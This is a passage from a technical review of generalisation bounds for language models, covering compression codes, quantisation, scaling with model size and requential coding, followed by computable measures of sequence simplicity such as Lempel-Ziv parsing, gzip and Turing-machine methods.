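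All these bounds include a penalty for the complexity of one particular set of weights, even if many other sets would behave identically. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, penalise the behaviour instead, by adding up the shares of the prior probability held by all versions of the model that have the same loss on every input. If two of three equally probable versions behave alike, the penalty for their shared behaviour is one bit smaller than for either version alone. For four-layer language models far smaller than GPT-2, the method gave modestly better bounds, between 0.60 and 0.66 bits per token, compared with 0.63 to 0.67 from a compressed code for the weights.

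### New tokens after old contexts

The left side of the token-level inequality is the expected loss averaged over the contexts that occurred in the training text, with only the next token drawn afresh, rather than the expected loss on new text. For a context like "The capital of France is", the fresh token will almost always be the one the model has already seen, so a good score there could come from memorisation alone. At the start of a sentence, thousands of continuations are possible, so the fresh token will usually differ from the one in the training text, and having memorised that one is no help.

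The inequality allows a model to do well after these contexts and badly after all others. Such a model would have to recognise its training documents, and LLaMA is large enough to do this in principle. If Amber's documents average 1,000 tokens, there are 1.2 billion of them, and 14 billion bits would allow more than ten bits for each, enough for a fingerprint that seldom mistakes a new document for an old one. LLaMA 2 clearly doesn't work this way, since it does well in tests on new text, but the bound doesn't imply that it would.

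Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge the restriction and offer two replies. One is that the next token is usually uncertain. They had LLaMA2-7B estimate the distribution of the next token after contexts from Amber, and found high entropy for many tokens. The entropy fell somewhat as the context grew longer but remained high overall. This answers the worry that a good bound could reflect only copying, but it doesn't show how the model behaves after a context it has not seen.

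Their other reply is that the quantity on the left side predicts performance on other tasks. They estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using fresh tokens from LLaMA2-7B. The estimates had a correlation of 97.9% with the models' published accuracy and 99.1% with their published perplexity (2 raised to the power of the bits per token) on reading and language-modelling tasks.

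These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They rest on four models that get better with size at nearly everything, so almost any measure that improves with size would correlate strongly with the task results. Since LLaMA2-7B stood in for the real source, the estimate also partly measures how closely each GPT-2 model agrees with a larger language model. Most importantly, the task results correlate with the quantity being bounded, not with the bound itself. For the rounded public models, the computed bound gets worse with size, from 7.61 bits at 124 million parameters to 10.47 at 774 million, while the task results improve.

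The restriction does no harm in some applications. Biologists who design antibodies often start from a known sequence of amino acids and look for promising changes, so they want predictions that follow familiar contexts. For a model with 94 million parameters, trained on families of human antibody sequences, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for guessing uniformly among the 29 possible tokens.

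### Comparison with Markov chains

A bound of 7.6 bits is hard to interpret alone, because a much cruder model might have one as low. Lotfi and colleagues tested this with Markov chains, which predict the next token by looking up the last k tokens in a table of counts. A chain with k = 0 uses only the overall frequency of each token. For comparison, they trained and compressed versions of GPT-2 small that could see only the last k tokens.

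| Tokens of context | Bound for GPT-2 small, rounded | Bound for Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| 1,024 | 7.6 | – |

With zero or one token of context, the table of counts has the lower bound. With two or more, GPT-2's bound is much lower, and at full context it is 2.9 bits below that of the best chain. The guarantee for GPT-2 therefore reflects more than the frequencies of words and pairs of words.

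The chains are a weak baseline, however. The researchers trained them on a million tokens and gave unseen combinations only the uniform share of probability from smoothing, which at α = 0.1 means a loss of 18.9 bits each time. Practical models of this type avoid most of that loss by falling back on a shorter context when the longer one is missing from the table. The bound of 22.4 bits at four tokens is also 3.5 bits above the largest loss that a smoothed chain can have on any token, so at least that much of it must come from the added terms, chiefly the size of the table.

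Lotfi and colleagues read the comparison as a sign that GPT-2 can capture long-range patterns. The GPT-2 column supports this only weakly, because extending the context from four tokens to 1,024 lowers the bound by just 0.3 bits. Most of the performance that the bound guarantees therefore comes from using the last few words.

### Bounds after pretraining

Developers usually adapt a language model to a task after pretraining, its main training phase. As with the image networks that started from ImageNet, the description needs to cover only the adaptation, provided that the pretrained model existed before anyone drew the task's examples. Lotfi and colleagues used this to measure the value of pretraining. They adapted GPT-2 with SubLoRA to two yes/no tasks, deciding whether two questions mean the same and whether a sentence is grammatical. The bounds on error for the two tasks were 35.3% and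 38.9% when they started from the pretrained model, and 71.7% and 53.4% when they started from random weights. Both bounds for random weights are above the 50% error expected from random guessing.

The condition that the pretrained model came first is hard to check, because many tasks use public datasets and developers rarely disclose everything their models were trained on. A base model that was trained on the examples isn't independent of them. The remaining bounds in this section all depend on this condition.

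**Prompts.** The shortest adaptations reword a model's prompt without changing its weights. The prompt then takes the place of the model h in the bound. A language model encodes the prompt, so a prompt with high probability under that model has a short description. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) applied this approach to detecting hate speech with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and only 150 to 300 labelled comments. An automatic search for the prompt with the lowest bound, rather than the lowest training error, chose "Is this hate speech?", which takes about 25 bits to encode.

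The bound on its error was 46.8%, while its error on test comments was 11.2%. The bound depends heavily on the code. The researchers had first told the coding model that the text to come would be a prompt for classifying hate speech, and without that hint the best bound they found was 88.2%. Even 46.8% is only slightly below the 50% error expected from tossing a coin, and Madras and colleagues concede that it's too high to be useful by itself. The prompts found by minimising the bound with a hint made fewer test errors than one found by minimising training error, but the confidence intervals overlap.

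**Reinforcement learning.** Many current models learn to reason by attempting problems whose answers a program can check and receiving a reward for each correct answer. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) computed bounds for the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B after this kind of training on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

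The new difficulty is that the model writes its answers at random, so its reward on a given problem varies between attempts, and the probabilities of the possible answers depend on the model being studied. Zhu and colleagues separate the randomness from the model by drawing the random numbers first. At each step they add noise from the fixed Gumbel distribution to the model's score for every token, then take the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. Once the noise is drawn, the answer is a fixed function of the problem, the noise and the model, so the usual argument applies if each problem and its noise are treated together as one example.

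To get a short description, they first trained a large adaptation without regard to its size. They then trained a much smaller one, with 3,984 adjustable numbers, to imitate it, and rounded each number to one of five values. The proof allows any method of finding the final model, so the large adaptation does not add to the length of the description. The final descriptions took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte, for training sets of roughly 440,000 to 2.5 million problems.

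Across the four subjects, the accuracy guaranteed by the bound was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the adapted model's. The largest gain was in writing database queries, where the base model scored 4%, the guarantee was 56% and the adapted model scored 64%. Some of that gain may come from learning the answer format that the checking program requires, rather than from getting better at writing queries. The guarantees apply to new problems from the same source as the training problems.

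Companies increasingly use one language model to judge whether another's output is safe. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) adapted five such judges, with up to eight billion parameters, to four sets of labelled examples. On the largest set, with 300,567 examples, the upper bound on the error rate was 100% after standard LoRA and between 16.9% and 22.6% after their most compact adaptation.

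That adaptation, LoRA-GT, trains as few as one number per layer and rounds all of them on a shared scale. For a judge with 32 layers, 32 two-bit numbers and one 16-bit scale come to 80 bits. Under the formula used earlier, 80 bits add about one percentage point to the training error with 300,567 examples and about 19 points with 792, the size of the smallest dataset. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter formula and obtain non-vacuous bounds even for that dataset. LoRA-GT is more compact than standard LoRA but less accurate, with a test error 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher on the largest dataset.

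Eighty bits can't hold much knowledge of what is dangerous, so nearly all of a judge's skill comes from its earlier training, which the bound does not count. The result is therefore better read as a certificate for a particular judge than as an explanation of why it generalises. The certificate covers only one source of prompts and one model producing the responses, with fixed settings. Lamb and colleagues note that changing any of these requires a new calculation on fresh labelled examples.

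## Whether the bounds improve as models grow

Larger language models predict new text better than smaller ones, but their generalisation bounds are not always lower. As models grow, bounds for SubLoRA models barely change, bounds for rounded models get worse, and bounds published since 2025 for compute-optimal models improve. Most of the difference comes from whether the code gets longer with the number of parameters and whether researchers increased the amount of text along with the model.

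### Larger models on the same text

Lotfi and colleagues trained SubLoRA versions of GPT-2 with between 124 million and 849 million parameters on OpenWebText. From the smallest model to the largest, the document-level bounds were 12.12, 11.96, 11.95, 12.10 and 12.01 bits per token. The researchers interpret this as improvement with size, but the largest model's bound is only 0.11 bits below the smallest's, and the second-largest model's is only 0.02 bits below it. They tried fewer training settings for the larger models, so more tuning might have lowered those models' bounds. Their bounds on classification error, however, favoured the smaller models.

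One would expect a nearly constant bound from this method. The SubLoRA message contains a short list of numbers whose length the researchers choose, so a network with 849 million parameters can have as short a description as one with 124 million. The bound therefore has no penalty for size, but it also improves little with size, because such a short description can hold little of what a larger network could learn.

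When the weights are rounded after training, the bounds clearly get worse as models grow. The table shows the token-level bounds that Lotfi and colleagues computed for public models, along with the ratio of dataset tokens to model parameters.

| Model | Dataset | Tokens per parameter | Bound (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | OpenWebText | 73 | 7.61 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | OpenWebText | 25 | 8.50 |
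| GPT-2, 774 million | OpenWebText | 12 | 10.47 |
| LLaMA2-7B, two bits | Amber | 171 | 4.28 |
| LLaMA2-13B, two bits | Amber | 92 | 4.51 |
| LLaMA2-70B, two bits | Amber | 17 | 6.14 |

(The paper's main results give 6.39 for LLaMA2-70B and its appendix gives 6.14. The higher figure probably belongs to the conversational version of the model, because the top-1 error printed beside it, 58.26%, is the one that the appendix lists for that version.)

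Every extra parameter lengthens the description of a rounded model, while the text stays the same. For LLaMA2 at two bits per weight, with α = 0.1, the added term grows by 2.5 bits per token, from about 1.15 at 7 billion parameters to 3.65 at 70 billion. The bound itself rose by about 1.9, so the larger model's better fit and the tuned smoothing together offset only about 0.6 bits of that increase. The bounds differ more with finer rounding. At four bits per weight, they are 4.49, 4.96 and 7.33 for the three sizes.

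In the antibody models, this trend has little to do with performance. Their bounds rise from 1.62 bits per token at 94 million parameters to 2.06 at 212 million and 2.41 at 377 million. Their validation losses are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.28, compared with 1.46 for guessing. The largest model does slightly better than the others on held-out sequences but has the worst bound. The proof is valid, and the bound rises because the code describing the model gets longer.

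### Growing the text with the model

Developers normally enlarge the training set along with the model. A 2022 DeepMind study, which produced the Chinchilla model, estimated that about 20 training tokens per parameter give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds for models trained at about this ratio.

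The quantity that matters in their bound is the complexity per token. With D training tokens and a description of L(h) bits, it is

$$C=\frac{L(h)\ln 2+\ln\frac{|K|}{\delta}}{D}$$

Here K is a finite list of settings used in computing the bound, and the logarithm of its length is negligible for a large model. If the code uses b bits for each of N parameters and D is 20N, then N cancels and C, the complexity per token, is about b ln 2/20 regardless of N. The penalty no longer grows as it does in the table above, so the bound improves with model size only if something else in it does.

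### The terms of the bound

The earlier token-level bounds rely on Azuma's inequality, which uses only the range of the loss and so must allow for losses that swing between the extremes at every token. In 1975 David Freedman proved a sharper inequality for martingales whose variance is small compared with their range. Applying it requires the variance under the true source of the text, which is unknown. Finzi and colleagues prove a version that uses only quantities measurable on the training text.

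Write h for the trained model, q for its rounded version and q_s for the rounded version after smoothing. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(q_s)\le \hat R(h)+C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{C}+\sqrt{2C}+\big(\hat R(q)-\hat R(h)\big)$$

The losses are in nats, the natural-logarithm unit, each equal to about 1.44 bits. As in the other token-level bounds, the left side is an average over the contexts in the training text, and only the next token is newly sampled.

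The complexity term is C ln V, where ln V is the loss from guessing uniformly over a vocabulary of V tokens. When C is 0.1, this term is a tenth of that loss. Azuma's inequality multiplies the range of the loss by the square root of C/2, which is 0.22 for the same C. Multiplying the range by C instead roughly halves the largest part of the penalty, and the advantage grows as C shrinks.

Loss variation is Σ√C. Σ is small when the model's actual loss at each token stays close to the average loss it would have if its own probabilities were correct. A model that guesses uniformly has the same loss on every token, exactly as its probabilities imply, so its loss variation is practically zero. A model that is often confident and sometimes badly wrong has a much larger Σ.

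The smoothing term, √(2C), accounts for mixing the predictions with uniform guessing. A small weight α on uniform guessing widens the range of the loss, which here adds C ln(1/α) to the complexity term, while a large α raises the loss on well-predicted tokens. Setting α equal to C roughly balances these two increases and keeps their sum below √(2C) for any C small enough to be of interest.

The last term is the quantisation gap, the increase in training loss that rounding causes.

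Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 and three bits per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, C is 3 × 0.693/20, or 0.104. The complexity term is then 0.104 × 10.8, or 1.12 nats, and the smoothing cost is 0.46 nats. They put the total gap at about 1.8 nats (2.6 bits) per token, which leaves roughly 0.2 nats for the remaining terms. Uniform guessing has a loss of about 10.8 nats (15.6 bits) per token. The Azuma bound for the same model, with α near 0.1, allows a gap of about three nats.

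A gap of 1.8 nats is still large. For a model with a training loss of 2.5 nats, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 4.3 nats on fresh tokens. That is equivalent to choosing uniformly among about 74 tokens, compared with about 12 for the training loss.

### The Pythia models

The main experiment uses Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Finzi and colleagues rounded the weights to four bits and followed the compute-optimal line from small models to large ones. Two terms fell as the models grew. The loss variation shrank, so larger models' losses stayed closer to what their own probabilities implied. The quantisation gap also shrank, so four-bit rounding degraded larger models less.

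The complexity and smoothing terms did not fall, because at a fixed four bits and 20 tokens per parameter they do not depend on model size. For a vocabulary of 50,000 they are 1.50 and 0.53 nats, so the bound on the gap stays above two nats, or 2.9 bits, for a model of any size. The loss variation does not vanish either, since Σ levels off at a constant. Under this code, the bounds improve with scale but approach a limit far above any gap seen in practice.

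Getting below that floor would require the number of bits per parameter to fall as models grow. Finzi and colleagues argue that this should be possible, because the amount of information a compute-optimal model learns grows more slowly than its capacity. They estimate this information with the subtraction described earlier, which gives the area between the loss curve and its final level.

If, for a model of given size, the part of the loss that more data can remove shrinks in proportion to D to the power −β, the area grows more slowly than the data, in proportion to D to the power 1 − β. In the Chinchilla study's fit, β was about 0.28, so ten times as much text gives about 5.2 times as much information. A model ten times as large has ten times as many weights to hold that information, so the information per parameter falls by nearly half with each tenfold increase in both data and model size.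 A network that stores less in each weight can lose more precision without harm, which fits the shrinking quantisation gap.

The argument supports a prediction but not a guarantee, because the difference is not a valid code length, and an actual code for the weights still uses a fixed number of bits for each weight.

### Bounds from requential codes

Requential coding sends the choices a teacher makes among a student's own samples. This gives a valid code whose length does not depend on the parameter count. Qiu and colleagues used this length in the bound of Finzi and colleagues. For comparison, they computed the same bound for an idealised form of rounding that shrinks an ordinarily trained model to four bits per weight without any loss of accuracy. No real rounding method does this, so the comparison favours rounding.

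They first held the amount of text fixed at two billion tokens. On OpenWebText split into single characters, with a vocabulary of 96, the requential bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the model grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters, where uniform guessing would give 4.56. The bound also fell with model size on image pixels and on web text split into GPT-2's tokens, as did the models' actual loss on test data.

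For four-bit rounding in the same test, the formula's complexity and smoothing terms add only 0.08 nats at 1.7 million parameters, because there are more than a thousand characters of text per parameter. At 247 million parameters they add 2.4 nats, more than the entire prequential bound, training loss included. The GPT-2 and LLaMA table has the same pattern, and since this calculation leaves out rounding error, the pattern must come from the length of the code.

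When the text grows with the model, at 20 tokens per parameter, four-bit rounding adds at least 1.16 nats per character at every size. The requential code's gap had fallen to 0.26 nats at 247 million parameters. By the same formula, a gap that small requires a code of less than half a bit per parameter, so no method that uses one bit or more per weight could match it. The requential bound also beat idealised rounding and tightened with scale on web text with GPT-2's vocabulary, where the models reached about a billion parameters.

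The reason is that the number of bits per parameter falls. Qiu and colleagues found that it followed a power law in model size across the five largest models they tested on image pixels and the five largest on web text. If this trend continued indefinitely, C and the guaranteed gap would both go to zero. Over the sizes tested, the prequential code thus gives a rigorous version of the trend that Finzi and colleagues had inferred by subtraction. Beyond a billion parameters the trend is an extrapolation, and many current models are far larger.

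### Shorter codes for larger models

Qiu and colleagues took the final loss of the smallest model in each family as a target and measured how many bits the larger models needed to reach it. The number of bits fell as the number of parameters grew about a hundredfold.

A larger network learns more from each batch, so it reaches the target after reading less text. The requential code adds a message at every training step, and its length is roughly the difference between the student's loss and the teacher's, summed over training. The code is therefore short when training takes few steps and the student's loss stays close to the teacher's. Rounding does not benefit from this faster learning, because it starts from the finished weights, and a larger network has more of them.

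Ensembles behave in the same way. Qiu and colleagues trained one, two, four or eight copies of a 77-million-parameter model from different random starting weights and averaged their predictions. All the copies trained on the same stream of batches, so a single message describes the whole ensemble. The eight-copy ensemble has 615 million parameters, yet it needed fewer bits than a single model to reach that model's final loss. Averaging cancels some of the copies' individual noise, so the ensemble follows the teacher more closely.

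Part of the advantage comes from computation. The receiver of a large model's code has to train a large model to decode it, and Kolmogorov complexity does not include that computation because it ignores running time. Qiu and colleagues think that smaller models might compress further with more computation, for instance if a larger model were used to code their training data.

### Repeated text

All the bounds so far concern models trained on each text once or nearly once. Qiu and colleagues also trained a model on the same 100 million tokens several times. The training loss kept falling, but the complexity penalty rose faster, and the bound was lowest after about one pass. They take this as a prediction that the gap between training loss and test loss gradually widens as the model begins to memorise.

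The penalty should rise over repeated passes, because models do overfit when they reread a small dataset often enough. But some of the rise comes from the method. A requential code never gets shorter, while the number of distinct tokens stays at 100 million, so the penalty would go up whether or not the model was memorising. The rate of increase is still informative, because the code grows very little once the student stops learning from its teacher.

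A different kind of certificate also gives a better bound for a larger model, but the evidence is much thinner. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by how many features from a fixed dictionary it uses internally. With 200,000 calibration examples, the bound was 14.84 for GPT-2 small, where guessing scores 15.62, and 13.60 for Gemma-2B, where guessing scores 17.97. Two models with different vocabularies cannot establish a trend. Some of Gemma's advantage may also come from its smaller dictionary, which had 16,384 features to GPT-2's 24,576. With 32,000 calibration examples, GPT-2's bound rose to 20.11 and became vacuous.

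### A falling ceiling and better performance

The theorem gives an upper bound, which holds with high probability, on the expected loss of a particular compressed model after contexts from its training text. For Qiu and colleagues, the compressed model is the student. The bound falls with size for the models tested. Finzi and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues both describe their results as proof that larger models generalise better, which is a broader claim than the theorem proves.

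A bound on the gap between training loss and loss on new text can fall without the gap itself shrinking. When a model is trained on each text only once, every batch is new to it when it arrives, so the training curve already estimates the loss on new text, and the gap is usually very small at any model size. Little of larger models' improvement on new text can therefore come from a smaller gap. They predict new text better because their loss is lower on all text, whether or not they were trained on it.

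Qiu and colleagues suggest that scaling might have stopped helping if the number of bits per parameter had not fallen, because models would have reached an irreducible generalisation gap. The theorem does not imply this, because it gives only an upper bound on the gap. Under four-bit rounding, that bound never drops below 1.16 nats for their character models, however large they are, yet those models have no such gap.

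It is also unclear whether compressibility causes the better performance. A network that learns quickly reaches a low loss and also follows its teacher closely, which gives it a short requential code. Low loss and a short code would therefore go together even if neither caused the other. If someone used a large model to code a small model's training data, as Qiu and colleagues propose, the small model's bound could improve without any change in how well it predicts.

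## Measuring how simple a sequence is

To test whether a language model gives higher probability to simple sequences, researchers need to measure how simple each sequence is. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, and for short strings its value depends mostly on the choice of programming language. Researchers therefore use computable measures, each of which detects only some kinds of pattern. The strings 0000000000, 0101010101 and the irregular-looking 0110100111 illustrate the differences between these measures.

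The crudest measure is the entropy of the symbol frequencies. The alternating string has five 0s and five 1s, so its entropy is one bit per symbol, or 10 bits in total. The irregular string has four 0s and six 1s, which gives a total of 9.7 bits. The alternating string is more complex by this measure because symbol frequencies don't depend on order.

### Copying and repetition

In 1976, Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv proposed a measure that takes the order of symbols into account. It cuts a string into phrases from left to right. Each phrase is the longest stretch that copies something earlier in the string, plus one new symbol. The copy may overlap the earlier text it is copied from.

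In 0101010101, the first phrase is 0 and the second is 1, since neither symbol has occurred before. The other eight symbols are one copy starting at the first symbol, so the parse is 0 | 1 | 01010101, with three phrases. The string 0110100111 also begins with the phrases 0 and 1. Its third symbol is a copy, but 10 has not occurred before, so 10 is the third phrase. Next, 10 is a copy but 100 is new, and then 11 is a copy but 111 is new. The parse is 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 111, with five phrases. The string of zeros has two phrases, 0 | 000000000.

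*Beyond Typical Strings* (Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the count by log₂ n, where n is the number of symbols in the string, to approximate the string's description length. The string of zeros scores 6.6 bits, the alternating string 10.0 and the irregular string 16.6. The irregular string's score is higher than the ten bits the string itself takes up, so at this length the scores are useful only for ranking.

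The parse depends on the direction in which the string is read. The string 0000000001 has two phrases, but its reverse, 1000000000, has three. Some researchers average the scores for the two directions.

Goldblum and colleagues measure binary strings more simply, by the length of the shortest block that gives the string when repeated and cut to length. The string of zeros scores 1, the alternating string 2 and the irregular string 10. This measure is easy to compute, but a small change to the string can change the score a lot. Changing the last symbol of the string of zeros to 1 raises its score from 1 to 10, the same as the irregular string, while its Lempel-Ziv count stays at two.

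### File compressors

The file compressor gzip replaces repeated text with references to earlier occurrences and gives common symbols short codewords. For short strings, the output is mostly fixed overhead, because a gzip file has at least 18 bytes (144 bits) of header, checksum and length information.

Compressors also work on bytes rather than bits. Leyva-Acosta, Acuña Yeomans and Hernández-Quiroz (2026), in *On the Empirical Agreement Between Compression and Program-Execution Approaches to Algorithmic Complexity*, found that gzip's algorithm gives nearly constant output lengths for strings of up to 35 bits packed eight to a byte. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, put the usual length below which compressors can't tell strings apart at around 100 bits. The three example strings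 therefore get about the same score.

Leyva-Acosta and colleagues argue that a compressor that lengthens its input can be a good measure of simplicity, provided that irregular strings come out longer than regular ones. They increased the variation in compressed length by writing each bit as a full character. Even then, strings of 12 and 13 bits produced too many ties, so they excluded these strings from the comparison.

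### Searching for short programs

Another approach is to choose a language so small that a computer can list its programs in order of length. Goldblum and colleagues did this for sequences of whole numbers. Their expressions combine only the number 2 and the position i, counted from 0, using addition, multiplication and integer division (written //, which drops the remainder). For example, (2 + i) × i uses two operations and gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest code for an expression that produces it.

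This measure detects arithmetic rules that involve no repetition. The sequence 0, 3, 8, 15, 24, 35 never repeats a number, so a method based on copying finds little to use. On the other hand, some repetitive sequences take more work in this language. The zeros need two operations, as in 2 // (2 + 2). The alternating string is the output of

$$i \mathbin{/\!/} \big(2\times(i \mathbin{/\!/} 2)+2 \mathbin{/\!/} 2\big)$$

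which has five operations, though a shorter expression may exist. Combinations of these operations can produce any finite string of 0s and 1s, including the irregular one, but finding the shortest expression for it requires a search. In practice, researchers list all the small expressions and study only the sequences that these produce.

Small Turing machines give a less hand-picked language. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a finite table with a set of rules for each of its internal states. The coding theorem method, the experimental approach mentioned earlier, scores a string by −log₂ of its share of the outputs of all machines of a given size. Soler-Toscano and colleagues covered all 26.6 trillion machines with five states and two symbols, using symmetries to avoid running most of them. They stopped each machine after 500 steps. In a test on 12.3 billion machines,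 only 50 halted between step 500 and step 5,000.

The string 0000 made up 0.41% of the outputs, which gives it a complexity of 7.93 bits, and 0001 made up 0.34%, which gives 8.19. The paper does not print values for the three ten-bit strings, but it ranks all 128 seven-bit strings in 31 groups, from most to least frequent. The first seven bits of the all-zeros string are in group 1, those of the alternating string in group 3 and those of the irregular string in group 23. Soler-Toscano and colleagues think the ranking agrees well with intuition. But 0011100, which reads the same in both directions, is in group 30, below the irregular 0110100.

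| Measure | 0000000000 | 0101010101 | 0110100111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of symbol frequencies (bits) | 0 | 10 | 9.7 |
| Lempel-Ziv phrases | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Shortest repeating block | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Operations in the shortest expression | 2 | at most 5 | needs a search |
| Turing-machine group of the first seven bits (of 31) | 1 | 3 | 23 |

The five-state machines produced every string of up to 11 bits but only some of the longer ones. There are about 3,600 times as many six-state machines, and *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* (2026) still gives five states as the largest size at which running every machine is practical.

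For longer strings, the block decomposition method adds up the Turing-machine complexities of blocks of up to 12 bits, as the QuBD measure does for network weights. It also ignores the order of the blocks, so if A and B are two different blocks, ABA and AAB have the same score.

### A language model's own code length

We can also measure how simple a sequence x is by its code length under a language model, −log₂ p(x). Adding the bits needed to describe the model gives an upper bound on K(x), but those bits are the same for every sequence, so they don't affect comparisons under one model.

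*The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) makes this relation precise for models that answer without a separate thinking stage. It treats the model as a computer whose program is the random number that drives its sampling, written in binary. The length of the shortest program that makes the model output x exceeds −log₂ p(x) by less than two bits. The code length is therefore a version of Kolmogorov complexity in which the model is the computer. Pass uses it to measure how much easier a prompt makes it for a particular model to produce a given text.

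GPT-2's code length is unsuitable for testing whether GPT-2 prefers simple sequences. A sequence's code length is minus the logarithm of the probability GPT-2 gives it, so the sequences scored as simpler have higher probability by definition. A model trained to print 0110100111 and almost nothing else would also pass this test if scored by its own code length, and that string would count as the simplest.

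Scoring one model's outputs with a different model avoids strict circularity but has a similar weakness. Two models trained on similar web text will assign high probability to mostly the same sequences. If thousands of web pages quoted the same random password, both models might give it a high probability, although it has no short description that doesn't rely on those pages. The similar scores would then result from similar training data rather than from the password being simple.

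A predictor that learns only from the string being scored avoids this problem. Context tree weighting, for example, predicts each bit from the bits just before it, using counts of what followed each context so far and averaging over many context lengths. Erturk and colleagues use its total code length as a complexity measure. Because it has no training data, its score cannot depend on earlier exposure to particular texts, as a language model's can.

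### Simple sequences that look random

All the practical measures can fail badly on a sequence produced by a short rule that leaves no repetition. The digits of pi are the standard example, because a short program prints them but gzip compresses them no better than random digits.

The irregular string 0110100111 also follows a rule. From the fifth bit onwards, each bit is the exclusive-or of the bits one and three places before it, meaning it is 1 if those two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. This doesn't show that the string is simple, because 171 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings follow some exclusive-or rule of this kind with at most four starting bits. Stating the rule and the starting bits also takes about as much space as writing out the string.

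For long strings, the same kind of rule gives a description far shorter than the string. For example, a sequence can start with 31 bits, not all zero, where each later bit is the exclusive-or of the bits 28 and 31 places back. The sequence runs for 2,147,483,647 bits before it repeats, and no stretch of 31 bits occurs twice before then. A program of a few hundred bytes can print the first eight million bits. Those bits contain no long repeats for Lempel-Ziv parsing or gzip to copy, so both score them about the same as coin flips.

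A different test could detect this particular rule, but a secure cryptographic generator stretches a short random seed into a long stream that no efficient program can tell from coin flips. An efficient compressor that regularly shortened such streams by 20 bits could tell them apart, because it could shorten fewer than one random string in a million by that much. So no efficient compressor can reveal that the stream has a short description.

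*A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* reports that Turing-machine estimates of pi's complexity are closer to its true, low value than entropy is. It also reports that block decomposition behaves like entropy when it loses accuracy. A table of 12-bit blocks cannot contain a program that computes pi, so it cannot reveal the rule that generates a million digits of pi.

If a model favours strings with few Lempel-Ziv phrases, this shows that it favours repetition. The universal prior favours repetition too, but it also gives a million digits of pi a far higher probability than a million random digits. An experiment that scores strings by Lempel-Ziv or gzip cannot test whether a model does the same.

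### Where the measures disagree

Leyva-Acosta and colleagues tested whether block decomposition and compressors rank strings in the same order. They used rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Among all strings of a given length between 12 and 25 bits, the correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.44. For random strings of 500 to 1,500 bits, it was below 0.06 at each length.

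Pooling the long strings of all lengths raised the correlation to 0.99. A control measure that replaced each block's Turing-machine complexity with its length also reached 0.99. The measures agreed because longer strings get higher scores on all of them. Any test of simplicity preference therefore has to compare sequences of equal length, or a preference for short sequences may look like a preference for simple ones.

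The near-zero correlations at fixed length are weaker evidence against the measures than they seem. Almost all random strings of 500 bits are incompressible, so the sampled strings hardly differed in simplicity. Researchers need samples that include simple strings, which random drawing almost never produces. For example, only two of the 2²⁰⁰ strings of 200 bits consist of a single repeated symbol, a share of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

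Erturk and colleagues reach such strings by working down through a series of complexity limits. For each limit, the program keeps a string whose complexity is below it, flips a random bit, and accepts the change only if the new string is still below the limit. It also records how often the string falls below the next lower limit. If this happened one time in ten at each of 60 limits, multiplying the fractions would show that strings below the last limit make up 10⁻⁶⁰ of all strings. The program also passes strings between neighbouring limits so that none gets stuck. For 30-bit strings, the estimates closely matched a count of all of the roughly one billion possible strings.

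The researchers then gave every complexity level equal weight and compared measures on 200-bit strings. Lempel and Ziv's 1976 measure and context tree weighting ranked the strings in similar orders, although the first counts copies and the second predicts bits. Lempel and Ziv's 1978 method, which builds a dictionary of phrases, gave low scores to many strings that block decomposition scored as complex, and vice versa.

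Equal weighting also showed that some measures are sensitive to small changes in a string. On a common scale from 0 to 200, flipping one bit of a uniformly random string changed the 1978 score by 3.0 on average and the 1976 score by 2.5. With equal weight on each level, the changes were 35 and 6.6. For context tree weighting, the average change was 4.1. A single unusual symbol can therefore greatly raise the 1978 score of an otherwise regular sequence. The sampling did not reliably reach the simplest strings under the 1978 measure, so the results for those strings are less certain.

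The number of distinct 12-bit blocks explained 99.8% of the variation in block decomposition scores for 200-bit strings. The Turing-machine values, which are meant to set this method apart from ordinary compression, had almost no effect on the scores at that length.

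## Whether trained language models give simpler sequences higher probability

Goldblum and colleagues used their small language of arithmetic expressions to test whether GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2020, gave simpler sequences higher probability. On average it did, and the largest model showed the strongest preference. But other features of simple sequences could explain much of the result, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a newer model.

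### The GPT-3 experiment

Goldblum and colleagues gave GPT-3 sequences generated by small expressions built from 2 and the position i. They wrote each sequence as text, with commas between the numbers and a separate token for every digit. They scored each sequence by summing the log-probabilities of its digits.

Every extra digit lowers this sum, so the researchers cut each sequence off after 30 digits. That is 30 terms for a run of zeros, and 14 terms plus the first digit of the 15th for 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on.

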